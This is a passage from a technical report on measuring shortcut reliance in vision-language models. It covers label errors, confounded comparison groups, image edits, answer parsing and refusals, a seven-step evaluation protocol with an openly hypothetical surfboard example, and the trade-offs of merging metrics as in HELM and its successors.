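The original labels marked many absent objects as present. This favoured models that readily answer "yes" and made more conservative models look worse at recognition than they were. Only 1.4 points separated the top 12 models, so sampling error could also have changed the ranking.

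The adversarial gap shrank by 29% to 46% for these five models. Most of the drop comes from companion objects that were labeled absent but were in the picture, or whose presence was debatable. Annotators are most likely to have overlooked common companions in a crowded scene, so label errors can look like reliance on a shortcut.

CelebA has a similar weakness. Hosseini and colleagues found that Qwen2-VL correctly identified 97% of the blond men, a group that ordinary classifiers often misclassify. In many cases where the model disagreed with the dataset's label, people couldn't tell whether the hair was blond.

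Wrong cue labels usually have the opposite effect, because they mix the groups together. On COCO, people confirmed that the cue was present in 89% of the top-ranked SpurLens pictures they checked and absent from 96% of the bottom-ranked ones. If the detector's mistakes are unrelated to the model's answers, the measured gap is:

Measured gap = (0.89 + 0.96 − 1) × true gap = 0.85 × true gap

A measured gap of 15 points would then mean a true gap of almost 18. But if the same pictures confuse both the detector and the model, the measured gap could be either too small or too large. *De-Biasing the Bias* (2024) shows that errors in group labels can cause a bias in comparisons that a larger sample doesn't reduce.

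The remedy for wrong labels is to have people check a random sample from every group without seeing the models' answers. If they check only the pictures where the model and the label disagree, they will correct the errors that lower the model's score but miss those that raise it.

### When groups differ in more than one way

Even when the labels are correct, a gap between two groups may have a different cause from the one the researcher assumes. Hirota, Hachiuma and colleagues studied this in *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks* (2025), using four photograph collections used to measure gender bias. They first trained classifiers to predict a person's gender from a single feature of the picture. With equal numbers of women and men, random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

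| Information given to the classifier | Accuracy across the four collections |
|---|---|
| List of objects in the picture | 71–81% |
| Background, with the person blacked out | 58–66% |
| Rough colours | 56–68% |
| Lighting | 50–60% |

The photographs of women and men therefore differ in ways that could affect a model's answers. To test this, the researchers blacked out 10%, 20% or 30% of the objects, blurred the background, shifted the colours or changed the brightness. They asked six multimodal language models questions such as "Is this person selfish?", with the options "yes", "no" and "unsure". The measure of bias was the share of "yes" answers for men minus the share for women, and the researchers calculated how much each edit changed it:

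Relative change = 100% × |bias before − bias after| / |bias before|

The weakest background blur changed LLaVA-OneVision's measured bias by 166% on one collection. Blacking out 10% of the objects changed it by 20% on average across the four collections. Changing brightness, the feature least related to gender, changed most results by less than 10%. The edits also changed rankings. On one collection, blacking out objects moved Qwen2-VL from the least biased model to the second most biased. The measured bias of contrastive models also changed, by up to 51%.

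The percentages can make small changes look large. The researchers excluded only biases below half a percentage point, so a bias that moved from +1 point to −0.7 would count as a 170% change. An edit can also reduce the measured bias by making a model say "yes" less often overall. If "yes" answers fall from 6% to 3% for men and from 4% to 2% for women, the measured bias halves, although the model is still 1.5 times as likely to say "yes" for men as for women.

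Hirota and colleagues conclude that current tests measure responses to these other features rather than gender bias. Their results show that the measured bias depends on the other features, but do not rule out a separate effect of gender. They recommend reporting each score with how much it changes under such edits.

The same problem affects shortcut tests such as CounterAnimal, where viewpoint and the animal's apparent size also differ between the two sets of photographs. Matching the photographs on these features helps, as does editing one photograph to change only the setting.

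### Flaws in edited and generated pictures

Editing keeps most of the picture the same, but it can introduce a new cue. When Hosseini and colleagues blacked out a howler monkey, Qwen2-VL's response mentioned the silhouette of an animal floating among the branches. They compared this method with deleting the image tokens that covered the object, which leaves no outline. For Llama-3.2, the hallucination gap was 16.7 points with the black shapes and 11.1 with the deleted tokens. For LLaVA, the gap was smaller with the black shapes (9.2 points) than with the deleted tokens (11.1). The size of a measured gap can therefore depend on the editing method.

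A control edit can separate the effect of the cue from the effect of editing. Suppose a model recognises 90% of surfboards in the original beach photographs, 84% after an image generator replaces each beach with a different beach, and 76% after it replaces the beach with a garage. The total drop is 14 points, but 6 of those points are also lost when one beach replaces another, so only the other 8 are evidence of reliance on the beach.

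Image generators can also have spurious correlations, which is why Hirota and colleagues used simple edits such as blurring. A generator prompted to show a surfboard in a garage might make the surfboard smaller or less realistic because it has seen few such examples. People can check for this by rating how clear the object is in each version. A result that holds for both edited pictures and ordinary photographs is stronger evidence than a result from either alone, because the two have different weaknesses.

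### Wording, missing answers and memorised pictures

The wording of a question can produce errors that look like visual ones. Hosseini and colleagues asked Llama-3.2 about completely black pictures, using three wordings of each question. It answered "yes" 7% of the time on average, but a majority vote across the wordings reduced this to zero, so the false answers must have depended on the wording. To avoid mistaking such effects for a shortcut, researchers can use several wordings in every group and report how much the gap between groups varies with the wording.

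Answer parsing, the step that turns a model's reply into "yes" or "no", can create a gap on its own. For example, a model might recognise 90% of surfboards in both settings but answer one in ten garage questions with a long description that the parser can't read. If the parser counts those replies as "no", perception accuracy in garages falls to 81%, which looks like a 9-point spurious gap.

Refusals can hide a gap in the same way. Suppose that, when it answers, a model recognises 95% of boards on beaches and 85% in garages, but it refuses one in ten beach questions because the pictures show people in swimwear. If refusals count as misses, its accuracy on beaches falls to 85.5%, and the 10-point gap shrinks to half a point. For pictures without a board, counting refusals as "no" makes hallucination look rarer than it is.

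Leaving out missing answers can still distort the gap between groups, because a model may refuse the hardest questions. Researchers can report the share of missing answers in each group to show whether they could matter. They can also calculate the gap twice, filling in the missing answers to make it as large as possible and then as small as possible. If the gap stays clearly above zero both times, missing answers can't explain it.

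Contamination, where a model has trained on the test material, can also make the model seem less or more reliant on shortcuts than it is. A model that has memorised the answers for a rare group will do well on it even if it uses a shortcut on new pictures. If it has memorised the original photographs but not the edited versions, its accuracy may drop after an edit whether or not the edit removed a cue. Testing without images can reveal answers that the model can get from the text alone, but not those it recalls only when it is shown a familiar photograph. Photographs taken after the model's training ended, and divided into the same groups, provide a better check.

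## What should a complete evaluation protocol include?

A complete evaluation tests a model for a particular use and separately reports misses, false alarms and answers taken from the text. Some of the seven steps below are published practice. Others are synthesis, meaning they combine published ideas and still need testing as a whole.

### The steps in order

1. State the intended use and list the cues that matter there. For surfboards, these might be beaches, waves and wetsuits. Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022), in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, the paper behind the HELM benchmark, advise users to decide which tasks and metrics fit their own use before they interpret any results. Adding a list of cues is synthesis.

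2. Audit the test for answers available without the image. Run the Test-set Stress-Test, then rewrite or remove the questions it flags. This is published practice, and it is cheap. Brown and colleagues needed about 36 minutes on one graphics processor for the 5,130 questions of VSI-Bench. A low score isn't proof that the test is clean, because a stronger text-only model might find more.

3. Build all four combinations of object and cue, as the creators of Waterbirds and SpurLens did. Where possible, give each picture of the object a twin with the object edited out and the setting unchanged. The four groups and the edited twins are both published practice, and using them in one test is synthesis.

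4. Fix the prompts, sample sizes and thresholds before running any model, and decide how to count refusals. HELM gave all its models the same prompts, so that part is published. Setting pass marks in advance is synthesis, borrowed from clinical trials. To measure a gap to within m either way when accuracy is near p, each group needs about 2p(1 − p) × (1.96/m)² pictures. For an accuracy of 90% and a margin of 5 points, that is about 280.

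5. Run every item with the real image, a blank image and a wrong image. Zafar and colleagues published this design. They also read 50 wrong answers per model to check whether the visual claims in them fitted the image. Splitting these results by group is synthesis.

6. Report every measure in the table below, along with the share of missing answers in each group. The measures come from published work, and the selection is synthesis.

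7. Repeat all of this after any fix, preferably on new pictures. Closing one gap can widen another, as happened with the repairs on UrbanCars. Rerunning the audit after changing the test is published practice, and rerunning every step for a repaired model is synthesis.

### The minimum report

| Measure | Failure it detects | Data it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | Poor results overall | Correct answers and the mix of groups in actual use |
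| Accuracy in every named group | Failure in one setting | Cue labels and enough pictures in each group |
| Worst-group accuracy | The most serious of those failures | The same |
| Perception gap | Missing objects when the cue is absent | Pictures of the object, with and without the cue |
| Hallucination gap | Inventing objects when the cue is present | Pictures without the object, with and without the cue |
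| Precision | "Yes" answers that are often wrong | Correct answers and the mix of groups in actual use |
| Paired consistency | Answers that don't follow the object | Pairs of pictures that differ only in the object |
| Blind accuracy, corrected for chance | Questions that the text gives away | The questions without images, and the chance level |
| Image sensitivity, next to its ceiling | Answers that ignore the image | Wrong images, and how often the correct answer changes |
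| A 95% interval for each figure | Differences that chance could explain | The number of pictures, and which answers share a picture |

### The report on models A, B and C

Suppose two customers are choosing between the three surfboard models. A photo archive wants a search tool that finds every surfboard, wherever it was photographed. A lifeguard station wants a beach camera that raises an alarm when it detects a stray board.

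The archive requires a perception accuracy of at least 90% both with and without a beach, because it must not miss boards. The station must not send people out needlessly, so it allows a hallucination rate of at most 10% on beaches. Both require the whole 95% interval to meet the threshold.

In the first draft of the test, annotators wrote a separate question for each picture, and a text-only model learned to answer 72% of them correctly. The designers replaced these with one fixed question, "Is there a surfboard in this picture?", and the model's accuracy fell to 50%.

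Each group has 100 images. The paired and image-removal results are invented to agree with the group accuracies. Numbers in brackets are 95% intervals.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 85% (81–88) | 85% (81–88) | 85% (81–88) |
| Board with beach | 98% (93–99) | 96% (90–98) | 95% (89–98) |
| Board without beach | 50% (40–60) | 96% (90–98) | 75% (66–82) |
| No board, with beach | 96% (90–98) | 50% (40–60) | 75% (66–82) |
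| No board, without beach | 96% (90–98) | 98% (93–99) | 95% (89–98) |
| Worst-group accuracy | 50% (40–60) | 50% (40–60) | 75% (66–82) |
| Perception gap, points | 48 (37 to 58) | 0 (−6 to 6) | 20 (10 to 30) |
| Hallucination gap, points | 0 (−6 to 6) | 48 (37 to 58) | 20 (10 to 30) |
| Precision, equal groups | 95% (90–97) | 79% (73–83) | 85% (79–89) |
| Paired consistency | 71% (64–77) | 71% (64–77) | 72% (65–78) |
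| Blind accuracy | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Blind accuracy, corrected for chance | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Image sensitivity (ceiling 50%) | 48% (43–53) | 48% (43–53) | 50% (45–55) |

All three models pass the image-removal tests. Each answers "no" to every blank image, which is correct for half the pictures, so none does better than chance without the image. When given the wrong image, they change their answers about as often as a perfect model would. But passing these tests doesn't rule out a shortcut, because the beach is part of the image. A model that answered from the beach alone would also have an image sensitivity of 50%.

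Paired consistency hardly separates the models either. A model that is right about 85% of the pictures must be right about both pictures in at least 70% of the pairs. Splitting the pairs by setting separates the models better. Model A gets 94% of the beach pairs right and 48% of the others, model B does the reverse, and model C gets 72% of each.

The archive should choose model B, the only one whose perception accuracy is reliably above 90% in both settings. The lifeguard station should choose model A. Its hallucination rate on beaches is 4%, and the interval's upper limit of 9.8% is just within the requirement. To confirm a stricter limit of 5%, the station would need about 1,800 pictures of beaches without boards, assuming the hallucination rate stayed at 4%. Model C has the best worst-group accuracy but meets neither requirement.

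The next table applies the same error rates to realistic numbers of pictures. Of the archive's 100,000 pictures, 1,000 show a board, and 700 of those were taken on a beach. Another 5,000 show a beach without a board. The camera takes 10,000 pictures of the beach, 100 of which contain a stray board.

| | Boards found | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Archive, model A | 836 | 3,960 | 17% |
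| Archive, model B | 960 | 4,380 | 18% |
| Archive, model C | 890 | 5,950 | 13% |
| Camera, model A | 98 | 396 | 20% |
| Camera, model B | 96 | 4,950 | 2% |
| Camera, model C | 95 | 2,475 | 4% |

On the balanced test, model A's precision was 16 points higher than model B's. In the archive, model B's is slightly higher, because few of the pictures show a beach and B makes fewer false alarms on the rest. Precision should therefore be calculated on the mix of pictures found in actual use. Boards are so rare in the camera's pictures that four out of five of model A's alarms would be false, so the station may need a stricter alarm threshold or a person to check each alarm.

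### Should the metrics be merged into one score?

A single score is convenient for ranking models or choosing among hundreds of versions saved during training. An automatic procedure needs one number to maximise, and few people will compare ten figures for every version. Liang and colleagues compare such scores to GDP and calories, and consider them useful for decisions even though they leave a lot out.

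The main objection to merging the metrics is that it lets opposite errors offset each other, which the separate metrics were meant to expose. Suppose a composite score averages four numbers: average accuracy, worst-group accuracy, 100 minus the perception gap, and 100 minus the hallucination gap. Models A and B both score 71.8, so the composite does not distinguish a model that misses boards from one that invents them. Model C ranks first with a score of 80, although it suits neither customer.

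Different weights can correct this, but only if someone chooses them well. If the archive counts the perception gap twice, model C still beats model B, by 80 to 77.4. If it counts the gap three times, B wins by 81.2 to 80. The composite also penalises some failures twice. When model A misses boards away from the beach, its worst-group accuracy falls and its perception gap widens.

Missing results can also distort a composite score. If nobody measured model B's hallucination gap and the composite averaged the other three numbers, B's score would rise from 71.8 to 78.3. *Balance of Benchmarks* (2026) studies how missing scores change the weight of each remaining result for a particular model.

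### How HELM and its successors handled many metrics

HELM tested 30 language models on 16 core tasks with seven kinds of metric: accuracy, calibration, robustness, fairness, bias, toxicity and efficiency. It measured 98 of the 112 possible combinations of task and metric. Liang and colleagues published the full grid of results for each model and left a single score to later work. They didn't believe any one way of combining the results could suit every user.

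Accuracy, robustness and fairness were strongly correlated across models, with some serious exceptions. TNLG v2, a model from Microsoft and NVIDIA, was the third most accurate on a set of questions about stories, at 72.6%. Its accuracy fell to 38.9% when the text included changes, such as typing errors, that shouldn't affect the answer.

*HELM Lite* (Liang, Mai and colleagues, 2023), a smaller version of HELM released a year later, dropped the altered texts because robustness and fairness had tracked accuracy so closely. This saved money, but a strong correlation across models doesn't protect a user who chooses an exception like TNLG v2. *HELM Lite* also dropped calibration, because users could no longer access the probabilities of many newer models.

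HELM's leaderboards ranked models by mean win rate, the share of other models that a model beats on a task, averaged over tasks. In HELM Lite, Liang and colleagues preferred this to averaging scores because it works even when the metrics have different scales. They acknowledge that a model's win rate depends on which other models are in the comparison.

*Efficient Benchmarking of Language Models* (2023) describes the mean win rate as a Borda count, a voting method that gives candidates points for their position in each ranking. Adding an irrelevant candidate can change the result. If we compare models A and B only on their perception and hallucination gaps, each wins once, so they tie at 50%. Suppose we add a model D with gaps of 60 and 20 points. D is worse than A on both measures but better than B on hallucination. A's mean win rate rises to 75% and B's stays at 50%, although neither has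 changed.

*VHELM* (2024) extended HELM to models that take images. It tested 22 models on 21 datasets covering nine aspects, such as visual perception, reasoning, bias and safety. It again ranked the models by mean win rate. GPT-4o came first overall but did less well on bias and safety.

Models with similar overall scores can differ greatly on individual datasets. Claude 3 Opus had a mean win rate of 47.0% and Claude 3 Haiku 44.7%. One dataset includes questions such as whether a person in a picture is a dentist or a dental hygienist, when the picture doesn't show which. The correct answer is "unclear", and a model that judges by apparent gender is using a spurious cue. Opus answered 58.7% of these questions correctly, but Haiku only 8%.

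*VHELM* also includes POPE but reports only accuracy on it, which merges misses and false alarms even before the win rate combines POPE with the other datasets. Having many metrics doesn't help unless at least one of them separates the two errors.

*AHELM* (2025) applied the same approach to models that take audio input. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest mean win rate (80.3%) but led in only five of the ten aspects. Its transcription accuracy also differed significantly between groups of speakers, which wasn't true of most other models.

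*AHELM* added simple baseline systems that turn speech into text and pass the text to a language model. One of them came sixth out of 17. Such a system can't recognise music, so its high rank suggests that a transcript is enough for much of the benchmark. It also transcribed speech better than most of the audio models, which explains part of its success. The comparison is a useful partial blind test.

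Another part of *AHELM* isolates the speaker's voice as a spurious cue. A male and a female voice read the same sentence, such as "Where is your pain?", and the model has to say whether the speaker is more likely to be a doctor or a nurse, or answer "unclear". The words fit both jobs, so only the voice could suggest a stereotyped answer.

Stanford CRFM's *HELM Arabic* (2025), one of the last HELM leaderboards, reported a mean score for each model. HELM stopped adding features and evaluations on June 1, 2026, according to Stanford CRFM's *Maintenance Mode Policy*. The software still works, but anyone who wants results for newer models has to run the tests themselves.

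### Thresholds or weighted sums?

Some researchers now study this choice as a voting problem. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) treats each metric as a voter that ranks the models. Its title refers to Arrow's theorem, which proves that no method of combining rankings of three or more candidates can always meet a short list of reasonable conditions. *Metritocracy* (2025) points to a similar result for benchmarks, a trade-off in which more varied tasks make the ranking more sensitive to irrelevant changes.

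A weighted sum at least makes the priorities visible. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) applied a voting method to HELM's results and let users count some metrics more than once. To choose an efficient model, for example, a user could count efficiency six times, accuracy four times and every other metric once. But a large enough advantage on the favoured metrics can still outweigh a serious failure on another.

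Thresholds prevent this. The archive never adds the two gaps together, so Model A's perfect hallucination gap doesn't help it meet the archive's requirement. Unlike a score of 77.4, a threshold such as "finds at least 90% of boards away from beaches" also means something to a customer, because it relates directly to how they will use the model.

However, somebody has to choose each threshold, and the choice may be hard to justify. *InstructEval* (2023) raises the related objection that scores scaled from 0 to 100 depend on experts deciding what counts as poor or excellent on each task. *Making Intelligence* (2022) goes further, arguing that "there is no value-neutral path to benchmarks with leaderboards." Thresholds also involve value judgments, but they make those judgments easier to see.

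A threshold can also pass one model and fail another that is nearly identical, and with small groups the difference is often due to chance. A model that truly finds 92% of boards meets the archive's 90% requirement, but a test on 100 pictures has only a 9% chance of showing this, because the model would have to get at least 96 right. Using larger groups is a better solution than lowering the threshold.

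The two approaches work well together. A team can first reject every model that fails a threshold, then rank the rest by the measure that matters most for the use. For example, the archive could reject models that find too few boards and rank the others by precision. A team can apply the same rule during training by choosing the version with the highest perception accuracy among those whose hallucination rate is low enough. This combination is the report's own synthesis. The team should still publish the full report, because another user may need different thresholds.

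### A reduced version

Many teams don't have cue labels, but they can still measure perception accuracy, hallucination rate, precision and worst-class accuracy, and run the blank-image and wrong-image tests.

| Without cue labels | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception accuracy | 74% | 96% | 85% |
| Hallucination rate | 4% | 26% | 15% |
| Worst-class accuracy | 74% | 74% | 85% |

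These figures still separate model A from model B, but they don't link either model's errors to the beach or reveal model C's shortcut. Worst-class accuracy is still useful for deciding when to stop training, as Yang and colleagues found.

A team can recover much of the missing information by labelling a small sample for the most likely cue. At 15 seconds a picture, one person can label 400 pictures in under two hours. A sample of 100 pictures per group is enough to reveal gaps as large as those in models A, B and C. The rare groups may take longer to find, but an object detector can suggest candidates. The test still covers only the cue the team chose to label.

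Teams that use a commercial model often can't see its probabilities, but they can still produce the minimum report, which needs only the model's answers. They can't compute calibration error or AUROC, so they can't check whether the model is overconfident. If precision falls after a fix, it is also harder to tell whether the model has become worse at recognising objects or just more likely to answer "yes".

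A cue can also change a model's confidence without changing its answer, as in Alavi's experiment with eight cues. A team that sees only the model's answers, not their probabilities, would miss such a shortcut until several cues were misleading at once.

Asking the same question many times is a partial substitute if the model's answers vary, because the share of "yes" answers estimates the probability of a "yes". With 20 repetitions, the standard error can be as high as 11 percentage points and the test requires 20 times as many queries, so it makes sense to repeat questions only for the groups where a shortcut seems most likely.
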